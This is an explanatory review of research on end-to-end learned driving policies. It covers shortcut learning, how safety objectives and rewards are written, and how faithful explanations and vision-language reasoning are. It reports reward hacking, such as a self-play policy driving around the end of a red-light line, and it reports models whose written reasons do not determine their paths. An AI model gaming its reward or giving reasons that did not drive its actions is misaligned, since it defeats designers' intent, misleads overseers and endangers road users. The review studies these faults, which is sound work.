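Recordings of driving contain cues that predict the driver's actions but don't cause them. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on the recordings can learn to brake when the light is on, which is almost always right in the recordings. But when the policy drives by itself, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the car may never brake. Seeing the light thus helps the policy match the recordings but can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this problem and proposed a remedy. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes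 the remedy in two stages: train policies for many different guesses about which inputs cause the driver's actions, then try them out to find the right guess. The researchers had tested it only in simplified settings, and the number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A policy that remembers its previous action can rely on that instead of a dashboard light. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses this version of the problem directly, without trial driving during training. The wider problem remains open. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of it has so far needed either its own fix or the expensive general remedy of asking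 an expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches.

Varied data can't rule out a cue that is right in every recording, which limits Elluswamy's argument that such data will rule out false patterns. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* gives an example from its own robot controller, where copying one of the inputs solves part of the imitation task exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. Removing it requires training the policy on the results of its own actions, which is one reason comma.ai trains its policy in generated worlds.

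The planners that scored well on nuScenes without using their cameras had found a shortcut of this kind. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) traced their success to the car's own state, such as its speed, and to the unbalanced dataset. A good nuScenes score was therefore almost no evidence that a planner had any representation of the road.

The earlier finding no longer holds for the best planners on later benchmarks. On NAVSIM, they score far above planners without sensor data, so the extra points must come from their sensors. However, the total score doesn't show which parts of the scene they rely on, and a planner could gain most of those points from road edges and the car in front.

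### Valid turns on an impossible map

Even a network that uses the right information may not have combined it into a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next turn in Manhattan taxi rides, which were written out as directions at each intersection. By most standards, the networks learned the map. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, they usually found the shortest route between two points, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

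Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. The maps had streets at physically impossible angles and flyovers where Manhattan has none. Ordinary trips had never exposed these errors, but the networks' route planning broke down when they introduced detours.

Checking one turn at a time is a weak test because very different situations often allow the same next step. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a 1,000-row version of Connect Four, in which a player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore propose two stricter tests. The first checks whether the model allows all the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection. The second checks whether it correctly distinguishes the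 continuations of two routes that end at different intersections, even if the difference appears only several turns later. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) has since used the taxi data to test a training method meant to produce more coherent maps.

The same idea applies to a street with a parked van. Two moments can look identical to the camera even though in one of them a child ran behind the van two seconds earlier. A good driver might do the same thing in both for the next half second, but the plans for after that should differ. A benchmark that compares only the next action would not detect that a policy had lost track of the child.

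Research on the board game Othello shows that a network can use an internal model that is not coherent. Richens and Everitt describe a network trained on the game whose activations contained the state of the board. When researchers altered that internal board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in training, which is strong evidence that the network used it. But Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to Othello networks and found that the networks were far from having recovered the true game.

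A driving network has one advantage over the taxi model, which received only a list of turns and so had to keep the whole map in its weights. A driving network gets new sensor data many times a second and can correct a poor internal picture of the road before it does any harm. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. That may be nearly enough for a clear lane in daylight, but it doesn't help with anything the sensors can't currently detect.

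Jeon and colleagues ran something like a detour test on driving policies by removing other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. With every other vehicle gone, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. They had apparently learned to rely on traffic to work out where the road went. The drop in performance was smaller with more training data, as Elluswamy would expect. But the largest training set had about 80,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or 200 hours of driving, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training on as much data as Tesla collects would remove the drop.

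## Can a safety objective be written into a learned driver?

Imitation training gives a driving policy a single objective, to match the recorded drivers, including their rolling stops. It also penalises errors of the same size equally, so a path half a metre too close to a parked van counts the same as one half a metre too far from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, point out that even planners that learn to predict the future are trained this way. These planners don't learn which nearby paths to reject.

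### Penalties, rewards and limits

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the imitation error:

L = L_imitation + λ·L_unsafe

The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters. Zhang and colleagues first search for paths that average between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human driver's path and score zero on NAVSIM's extended score, for instance because they leave the road. If one of these unsafe paths is a metres from the human's path and d metres from the policy's, the penalty is max(0, 0.9a − d). For an unsafe path 0.8 metres from the human's, the penalty applies when the policy's path is less than 0.72 metres from the unsafe one. The penalty is zero when the policy drives exactly like the human, so it doesn't conflict with perfect imitation.

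Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected sum of rewards, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The choice of reward matters a great deal. In *HAD* (2026), a distance-based reward led to an extended score of 62.6, while using the PDM score as the reward led to 87.8. (Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the two scores share most of their parts.)

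Engineers can also set a limit. They maximise J(π) on the condition that C(π), say the expected number of collisions per trip, stays at or below c. Training then works with J(π) − λ·(C(π) − c) and adjusts λ as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − c))

Here η is a small step size. While the policy crashes too often, λ rises, which increases the penalty for collisions. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls. Nobody has to guess the right weight in advance, but the limit applies only to the average over the simulated trips. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 trips satisfies a limit of one in 10,000 even if every crash happens outside a school. Training on a safety objective improves the average result in the situations it samples, whereas a guarantee has to hold in every situation of a stated kind.

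### What a weighted sum will trade

Progress and time margin each make up 5/12 of the PDM score's weighted average, and comfort makes up 2/12. Suppose traffic ahead is slowing. A plan that keeps its speed gets full credit for progress and comfort but fails the time margin, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A more cautious plan that slows gently, covers 60 per cent of the distance and keeps the margin scores higher, at (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83.

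Now suppose only hard braking would keep the margin. The braking plan covers 20 per cent of the distance, fails on comfort and scores (1 + 5 + 0)/12, or 0.50. The risky plan scores higher because its progress and comfort together outweigh the lost margin. If the time margin were a multiplier, the risky plan would score 0 however much progress it made.

Even a multiplier allows some trading of safety for speed when the outcome is uncertain, because training maximises the average score. If a fast plan scores 1 when nobody steps out and 0 when it hits someone, its average score is 1 − q, where q is the chance of a collision. This beats the cautious plan's 0.83 whenever q is below about 17 per cent. Also subtracting 1,000 points for each collision would lower that threshold to about 1 in 6,000.

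The objective must also reward progress, because otherwise a car could avoid driving into anyone by staying parked. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tested a planner with and without a progress term on 36 simulated routes. With the term, the car completed 75 per cent of the route on average and had 10 collisions. Without it, the car completed 58 per cent and had 2. The overall driving score was higher with the term (63.6 against 53.1), even though the car crashed four times as often per kilometre. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tried a progress reward that depends on safety, which raised the PDM score by only 0.1 points. Doubling the reward's weight removed the gain.

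### Traffic rules as numbers

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "always keep 2 metres away" or "at some point, stop". Its main attraction for training is the robustness value, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives the standard definitions. "Always" takes the worst moment and "at some point" takes the best one. For a clearance of 2 metres, the value is

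ρ = minₜ (clearance(t) − 2)

so a path that comes within 1.4 metres of a cyclist gets −0.6. A stop sign could require the car, at some moment before the line, to be within 3 metres of it and slower than 0.1 m/s:

ρ = maxₜ min(3 − distance(t), 0.1 − speed(t))

A car that slows to 1.5 m/s near the line and rolls through gets a score of −1.4. Training can raise the score by slowing the car further there, until it counts as stopped. But the formula compares metres with metres per second, so designers still have to choose how to weigh one against the other.

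The minimum and maximum also make training difficult, because only one moment of the trajectory affects the result. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025), a robotics paper, found direct training on the robustness value unstable and used a smooth approximation instead. A common approximation of the minimum is −(1/k)·ln Σ exp(−k·xᵢ), which is never higher than the true minimum. With 40 moments and k = 10, it can be up to 0.37 too low, so the car may keep more distance than the rule requires. A larger k is more accurate but makes the result depend mostly on one moment again. The paper also allowed only fairly simple rules, because complicated ones again made training unstable.

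If the positions used in the formula are correct, a positive value means that the trajectory obeys the rule, but the policy may still produce one that breaks it next time.

### Safe and unsafe pairs

In preference training, the policy learns from pairs of paths, one better than the other. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, build such pairs with a short program that checks each path in three steps:

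1. It simulates how the car would follow the path.
2. At each moment, it places five points at the car's corners and centre.
3. It counts the moments when any point is off the road or inside another vehicle, and records the smallest clearance.

During training, the program uses the true map of the scene. If some of the planner's five proposals pass and others fail, it pairs the passing path that has the most clearance with the failing path closest to the human driver's. Training adds this term to the usual imitation loss:

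−ln σ(β·[ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)])

Here ℓ is the network's error in reproducing a path, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The term shrinks as the network's error on the safe path falls relative to its error on the unsafe one. Training on just 462 pairs raised the extended score from 90.69 to 91.61. Training on the safe paths alone gave about 60 per cent of that gain.

Yu and colleagues argue that a network doesn't need to learn to detect violations, because geometry determines whether the car's outline overlaps another vehicle. A car on the road lacks the true map, so they train a network to predict it from camera images and run the same program on the prediction. If the program finds a violation, or a clearance of 0.4 metres or less, the planner proposes a second path and the program determines whether to switch.

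The program added 0.30 points when used this way on the original planner, and the best learned verifier added 0.26. Another learned verifier, which received the same predicted map and trained on 66,385 labelled examples, did no better than the program. These differences are too small to show that the program is more accurate, but the learned verifiers had no measurable advantage over it, and an engineer can recompute the program's answer by hand. *DriveReward* (2026) reports a similar result. Its vision-language model learned to predict the PDM score, and training on those predictions raised a policy's closed-loop score from 40.2 to 51.4, but the computed PDM score was still the better reward.

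On scenes where the original planner had failed, the program, using the true map, caught 79 per cent of the collisions that the official benchmark found but only 63 per cent of the departures from the road. Replacing the true map with the predicted one changed the clearance to the road edge by half a metre on average, more than the 0.4-metre alarm threshold. Over 12,146 scenes, the switching fixed 53 serious failures and caused 9. The occupancy map covers vehicles, so the program would apparently accept a path through a pedestrian.

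Some planners start from a random path and remove the noise in small steps, which gives engineers another place to apply a rule. After each step they can move the path a little in the direction that reduces a cost:

x ← x − s·∇C(x)

C might measure overlap with other vehicles, and s sets the strength of the push. Engineers can change C without retraining the network. But the car needs a description of the scene to compute C, and a strong push can produce a path unlike any the network learned to drive.

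### Driving on a written reward alone

A policy can also learn to drive with no human examples. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 road users share one small network and learn by driving among each other. They covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine. The reward function fits on a page. Reaching a waypoint adds 1 point, a collision subtracts α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in m/s, and running a red light subtracts up to 1 point. Smaller terms cover factors such as comfort and lane position. With α at its maximum of 3, a crash at 10 m/s cancels the reward for four waypoints.

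The reward weights vary from one simulated driver to the next, and the network receives each driver's weights as inputs. Engineers can therefore make the finished policy more careful about red lights by changing a weight, without retraining. This is an unusually direct way to specify behaviour, though a weight only sets how heavily running a red light is penalised and doesn't rule it out.

The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them to be avoidable and its fault. With every simulated driver set to prioritise safety, the cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with some people who don't prioritise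 safety. The policy also received the positions of nearby road users directly, so the result provides little information about perception.

Later work has begun to add cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used a GIGAFLOW policy to teach the camera-based planner DrivoR, which then scored 14.6 points higher than an imitation-trained version in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM. But according to *OPTED* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning for end-to-end policies at the scale that superhuman driving would require.

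### Safety training in closed loop

Zhang and colleagues also used HUGSIM to test their penalty for unsafe paths, which they combined with training to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones. They compared the result with DriveWAM, the planner design they built on:

| Difficulty | DriveWAM | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
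| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

The overall gain comes entirely from the easy scenarios. On NAVSIM's hard test, the extended score rose from 37.7 to 40.4, but the collision scores didn't improve. The policy mainly got better at staying on the road. The collision scores may not have improved because the unsafe examples came from scenes in which the other traffic follows a recording, so the policy never saw that traffic react to it.

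Training on artificial dangerous scenes has had larger but uneven effects. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), this training cut the closed-loop collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent, but that of another, UniAD, only from 66.7 to 65.2. SparseDrive's detection of the other road user improved much less, from 93.5 to 96.7 per cent, so most of its gain must have come from better responses to things it could already detect. The tests are deliberately difficult, but SparseDrive still crashed in more than a quarter of them, so the training made it more likely to avoid collisions without coming close to guaranteeing that it would.

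### Gaps in the reward

A policy that maximises a written reward can find ways to earn it that its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This manoeuvre accounted for 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others were counted because the test, unlike the training penalty, also penalised cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

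The proposed fix is an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights in the same test, even though it modelled them in much the same way, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell. So it is hard to predict from the reward alone which gaps in it a policy will exploit.

GIGAFLOW's designers had to prevent a different problem, in which discounting later rewards can make running a red light better than waiting. The discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a 10-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3 per cent and a 60-second wait by 18 per cent. If the rewards ahead are worth 4 points, a driver that waits a minute loses about 0.7 points, so it does better by running the light if the penalty is 0.5. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. The policy still waited at longer lights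 in the benchmarks, but its obedience depended on that limit, which is part of the simulated world and not of the reward.

Benchmark scores also have gaps, such as one based on human ratings that checks a path only at 3 and 5 seconds. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on this score could drift between those times, so the paper uses a training reward that checks every second. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot using closed-loop training and examined the front collisions for which the policy was at fault, but the cause of these is less clear. In 31 of the 35 where the human driver's timing was known, the policy was ahead of where the human had been, typically by 2 seconds. A written pace rule and a minimum speed may have contributed, but no experiment removed them separately.

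Designers can repair a reward after seeing how a policy trained on it behaves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which people compare the policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. The method then corrects the reward only where it was too high, and it can correct only the exploits that appear in those comparisons.

### Laws that resist a formula

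Some traffic laws are easy to express in formal logic. A speed limit, for example, is a comparison between two numbers. In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues formalised interstate traffic rules in temporal logic, and *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model to help translate rules this way. Once a rule is in this form, software can check a recorded drive against it or turn it into a training objective. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles conflicts between formal rules by ranking them by priority, much as a rulebook does.

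Other laws depend on judgement. California forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions, which is close to what NHTSA is asking about the Waymo car outside the school. The RSS rule about limited visibility can replace "reasonable" with a maximum speed, but someone has to decide how fast a hidden child might run and which parked cars to worry about, because the law doesn't specify either.

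Yielding is even harder to write into an objective. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road 60 metres ahead of another, whose driver eases off the accelerator. Whether the first car failed to yield depends on whether the second driver would have slowed anyway. Sisask and colleagues write that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded, so they left yielding out of their reward. They then tested the policy in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one at a stop line on a side road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its yielding in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid crashes without learning who had priority, which could be dangerous among human drivers who expect it to follow priority rules.

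A rule against crossing a solid centre line needs an exception, because drivers may need to cross it to get round an obstruction. The rule then becomes "never cross unless the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear", and somebody has to define "blocked". If a lane counts as blocked once the vehicle ahead has stood still for ten seconds, the car will try to overtake a queue at a red light. If the definition requires an empty driver's seat, the car may wait indefinitely behind a delivery van with its driver still inside.

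Developers can use human driving to teach conventions that nobody has managed to write down. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and it adds a reward for driving the way a model of human drivers would. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding 30 minutes of human driving to self-play on 100 maps cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent. The rate was 21.8 per cent with three hours of human driving, and 5.8 per cent with self-play on 1,000 maps and no human data. Human examples also bring back the rolling stops, so developers who use these examples to teach yielding still need a written rule, or carefully selected recordings, for stop signs.

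## Can people find out why the car did what it did?

Suppose a learned policy rolls through a stop sign. Either it failed to detect the sign, or it detected the sign and copied human drivers who roll through. The speed log looks the same in both cases, but engineers would fix the first fault by improving perception and the second by changing the training. To tell the faults apart, they need an explanation of the decision and a way to check that explanation.

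An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives helped to produce the decision. To test this, engineers change the reason, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the car's display shows a pedestrian as the reason for braking. If engineers replace "pedestrian" with "clear road" inside the system, the car should plan to brake less. If the plan stays the same, the displayed reason did not affect it.

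Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which is a true account of how the network chose its path, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving but may not be a true account. An explanation can also be consistent with the car's actions without being faithful. A policy that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slows down might have slowed down whatever it wrote. A faithful explanation has to be consistent, so consistency checks can expose false explanations, but they can't confirm true ones.

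### Heat maps

A heat map colours the camera image to show which regions contributed most to a decision. One way to make it is to start from the network's score for the chosen path and divide that score among the inputs of each layer, working backwards:

Rᵢ = R · zᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ

Here R is the share a unit received from the layer above, zᵢ is the value of its input i, and wᵢ is the weight on that input. If a unit's share is 0.9 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, the inputs get 0.6 and 0.3. The division repeats layer by layer down to the pixels.

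The map shows where the network detected something that affected the score, but not what it detected. Outside the school in Santa Monica, a bright patch on the double-parked SUV could mean that the network treated the SUV as an obstacle to drive around or as something that might hide a child, and only the second would be a reason to slow down early.

*Driving the Wrong Way*, by Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard, lists other ways in which these maps mislead. A decision may depend on the lighting, the weather or the car's own speed, none of which has a particular place in the image. In one of the planners they studied, the structure of the image network tends to produce a bright area in the middle of the map, which can hide the real signal. It is also hard to show on a map that a decision depended on something being absent. For example, that planner gives a path its best traffic-light score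 when there is no traffic light, which leaves the map nothing to highlight.

Developers can train a network so that its maps are small and sharp. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with a single-camera policy and found that better interpretability went together with fewer infractions in the CARLA simulator. This doesn't establish that the maps are right, but a sharp map makes the faithfulness test easier, because engineers can cover the one highlighted region and see whether the steering changes.

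### Scores, and the features behind them

A path may not depend on the boxes a network displays, so separate scores for each candidate path are more useful than the boxes. GTRS, one of the two planners in *Driving the Wrong Way*, estimates each part of the benchmark score separately, as DrivoR does. Changing one estimate can change which path the planner chooses, and an engineer can see when a path lost because of its collision estimate. The other planner, iPad, concentrates on a single overall score, which doesn't show which part made a path lose.

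The estimates don't reveal what in the scene made a path look dangerous. To find out, Motzkus and Bernhard inserted a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal numbers as a few active features, just before the scoring stage of each planner. For GTRS they settled on 256 features, with at most 64 active at a time. They then traced the connections from features to scores:

1. A quick calculation based on gradients estimates how strongly each feature affects each score.
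2. For the most promising features, they replace the feature's value with its average over the dataset and measure how much the score changes.
3. They keep the connections whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect on that score.

The second step is a real intervention, which a heat map lacks.

Several features were most active when a car was ahead, and they affected every score, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute the influence of one of them, feature 58, to a pattern in the data. When a car is close in front, both cars are often near a junction or a light, so the planner can use the car as a substitute for the light. This could go wrong at a red light with no queue. The planner almost never ran a red light in the benchmark, though presumably many of the scenes have no traffic light. The same features also worked as they should, affecting the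 collision scores much more strongly for candidate paths likely to hit the car ahead.

Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features in the planner iPad, and they could measure no influence of that camera on the planner's output. People therefore can't tell from a list of the car's sensors whether the planner takes account of vehicles approaching from behind. The training data apparently never made this necessary, and Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other planners trained on NAVSIM have the same gap.

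A feature can also be active without supporting the decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was among the most active, but it counted against the chosen path, which was straight ahead. Listing the active features would have given a misleading explanation of that decision.

Motzkus and Bernhard then edited the planner by setting three features to zero. This raised the extended benchmark score from 49.6 to 59.3 out of 100. The planner became more cautious. Its score for staying on the road rose from 74.6 to 87.5 and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 91.8 to 97.2, while its progress score fell from 63.8 to 53.8.

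Part of that gain only makes up for damage done by the autoencoder. GTRS scored 52.4 without it, so the edited planner beats the original by 6.9 points, not 9.7. Other autoencoders also changed the score. One with 128 features lowered it to 41.8, even though it preserved 98 per cent of the variation in the internal numbers, and one with 1,024 features raised it to 55.2 before any editing. The features therefore describe a slightly different planner from the one that would be in the car, unless developers leave the autoencoder in place.

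The edit is also better evidence that engineers can control the planner than that they understand it. Motzkus and Bernhard picked feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They don't identify what the three features represent or compare the result with suppressing three others. The test shows that these features affect the driving, but the engineers still don't know why the original planner left the road in a quarter of the scenes. Labeling the features by the scenes that activate them might not help much, since Gagvani and colleagues found that such labels are a poor guide to what a feature does.

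### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional worked in the opposite order. They chose the concepts first and then forced the decision to pass through them. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, call the system CW-Net and built it around an existing planner. That planner receives a list of objects from a separate perception system and draws up 146 candidate paths. It combines each path with the scene in a vector zᵢ, and a last layer R turns the vector into a score. CW-Net replaces that layer with two new ones:

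cᵢ = C(zᵢ), score = R′(cᵢ)

C estimates eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ receives only those estimates, and the car follows the path with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues trained C on labelled scenes. They also trained the whole addition to make the same choices as the original planner, and left the rest of the planner unchanged. In simulation, the driving results differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent.

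This design does better on the faithfulness test than any other here because it is built so that changing the concept values changes the scores. The concepts themselves are much less reliable. Their average accuracy was 54 per cent and their precision 23 per cent, so when CW-Net reported a concept, that concept was present less than a quarter of the time.

Surprisingly, a few poorly detected concepts can reproduce the choices of a planner with 146 options. The labels describe the type of scene, so they appear to be the same for every candidate path in it. If so, R′ must choose between paths using small differences in the concept values that the labels don't account for, and "close to cyclist" may carry information unrelated to cyclists. Researchers call this information leakage. A researcher working on a different concept-based method told MIT News that a model trained for performance may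 be using concepts nobody knows about. The decision still depends on the concept values when there is leakage, but their names become a less reliable guide to what they represent.

Kenny and colleagues tested the system in a real car on a private track and waited for unexpected events. Three of these events show what such a display can and can't do.

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up zone. The safety driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from the parked vehicles, the value fell and the car drove on. The car was using a different version of the system, in which the concept classifier runs alongside the planner and doesn't affect its choice. The evidence that closeness to the parked vehicles caused the stops therefore comes from what happened when the driver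 moved the car, not from the system's design.

At another spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before it stopped. The car stopped there again after the researchers removed the cone. There was no vehicle, so the concept described the road incorrectly, but it explained well why the planner stopped. A concept with a low accuracy score can therefore still provide a useful explanation, and an engineer looking for faults may learn most from the concepts that are wrong.

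In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed and began engaging the system at lower speeds. The researchers later discovered that nobody had configured the planner to receive cyclists as inputs, and that it had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate backup system had braked each time, which hid the planner's fault from anyone judging it by the car's behaviour.

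Kenny and colleagues tested whether the explanations help other people by showing replays of these events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. After seeing the concept values, eight of the nine and 27 of the 30 improved their answers about the reasons for the car's actions, either by switching to the right reason or adjusting their confidence in the right direction.

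Another 100 people watched clips from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove and CW-Net ran in the background. In surprising situations, the group that saw the concepts did better than a group that saw only data about the car's motion, by 1.0 standard deviations on questions about why the system acted and 0.6 on questions about what it would do if something changed. The second result is more informative, because participants could probably answer the first kind of question by reading the display. In unsurprising situations, the concepts made no reliable difference. All of the tests used recordings on a screen, so nobody had to decide in a second whether to brake.

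### Reasons in words

A vision-language-action model takes in images and produces text and a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo models write one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and a second network then generates the path from the first network's internal state. Alpamayo-R1 was trained on examples, and Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. These sentences are far easier to read than a list of features, and they can include concepts that designers didn't list in advance.

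Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on the sentence. They let a model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model generate a path from the edited version with the same images. Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

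effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

where the distance is the average gap between two paths. They also blanked the cameras to see how far each path would move without any view of the road. Three of the models ran on the same set of 349 recorded driving events:

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Shift with blank cameras | Path went the stated way |
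|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 did best on the faithfulness test. It was the only model that responded clearly to all three ways of changing the decision (rewriting it, negating it, and replacing it with a sentence from another scene), so its text has some influence on the path. But even the largest effect was only a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the sentence moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, which suggests that the network would usually have planned the same path without it.

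AutoVLA's path nearly always matched the decision stated in its text, but changing that decision affected the path less than removing the text did. The model is clearly consistent but not very faithful.

The last column shows that when Alpamayo's sentence announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side less than half the time. The measure is rather crude because it uses only the side on which the path ends. A car that nudges right within its lane on a road that bends left would count as a contradiction. Alpamayo's sentences often describe such small moves, which probably explain some of the 84 mismatches. Measuring the path against the lane would be better.

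Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object named in the model's reasoning, then ran the model again. The new reasoning text never described the removed object as still there, which is encouraging, but the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described a nudge to the left for another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

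A weak response to edited text isn't necessarily bad for safety. If the camera shows a red light and somebody inserts "the path ahead is clear", a good policy should ignore the sentence. A policy whose path depended entirely on its text would pass the faithfulness test, but a single wrong sentence could make the car crash. Developers may reasonably prefer a path that depends mostly on the images, but then they can't offer the sentence as the reason the car took that path.

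Other tests gave similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene were affecting the car. At a green light, for example, the light matters now, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter if they stepped out, and a van parked off to the side doesn't matter. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (a correlation of −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9 per cent right, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, although part of the shortfall may be because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that contradicted each other and its path didn't change, but the larger test by Manalu and colleagues shows that this isn't true in general.

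Foutter and colleagues, who include a researcher at Nvidia, examined how reinforcement learning affects the reasoning Alpamayo writes. An annotator compared the model's answers for 200 scenes before and after this training. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. If driving can improve without better reasoning, training on driving alone can't be expected to improve the reasoning.

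They therefore trained their own model with an added reward for consistency. A second network, called Pinocchio, checks five links, including whether the description matches the scene, whether the reason supports the chosen manoeuvre and whether the path carries out that manoeuvre. On recordings from Germany, the share of outputs in which every link held rose to 61 per cent, from 43 per cent after training on path accuracy alone. The average path error also rose slightly, from 4.2 metres to 4.3. Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and judged the results, so the labels and judgements may contain the same errors. Foutter and colleagues also say that a policy could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

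The same paper tested the models on rare dangers by using an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency produced both a suitable reason and a suitable path in 7.6 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 4.6 per cent. The difference is about two scenes, five against three, which is too small to establish that one model is better. The artificial images may also have made both models perform worse. In one case, Alpamayo's written reasoning was to yield to the cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down.

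### Engineers, investigators and regulators

An engineer needs to find a recurring cause that someone can change. Tracing features to scores suits this because it can reveal faults nobody was looking for, such as the unused rear camera. The engineer can then test a suspected cause with new scenes, such as red lights without a queue. Concept layers also help, especially during trials of the car. Kenny told MIT News that live explanations let people test the system during deployment instead of just wondering why it stopped.

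A crash investigator has to explain a single event. NHTSA wants to know whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica was cautious enough before the child appeared. With the recorded sensor data and the exact version of the software, an investigator could rerun those moments without the school signs, then without the double-parked SUV, and compare the planned speeds. If the speed never changed, neither the signs nor the SUV had made the car more careful. This test works even if people can't interpret the driving policy, as long as the developer has kept the data and the software can repeat a run exactly.

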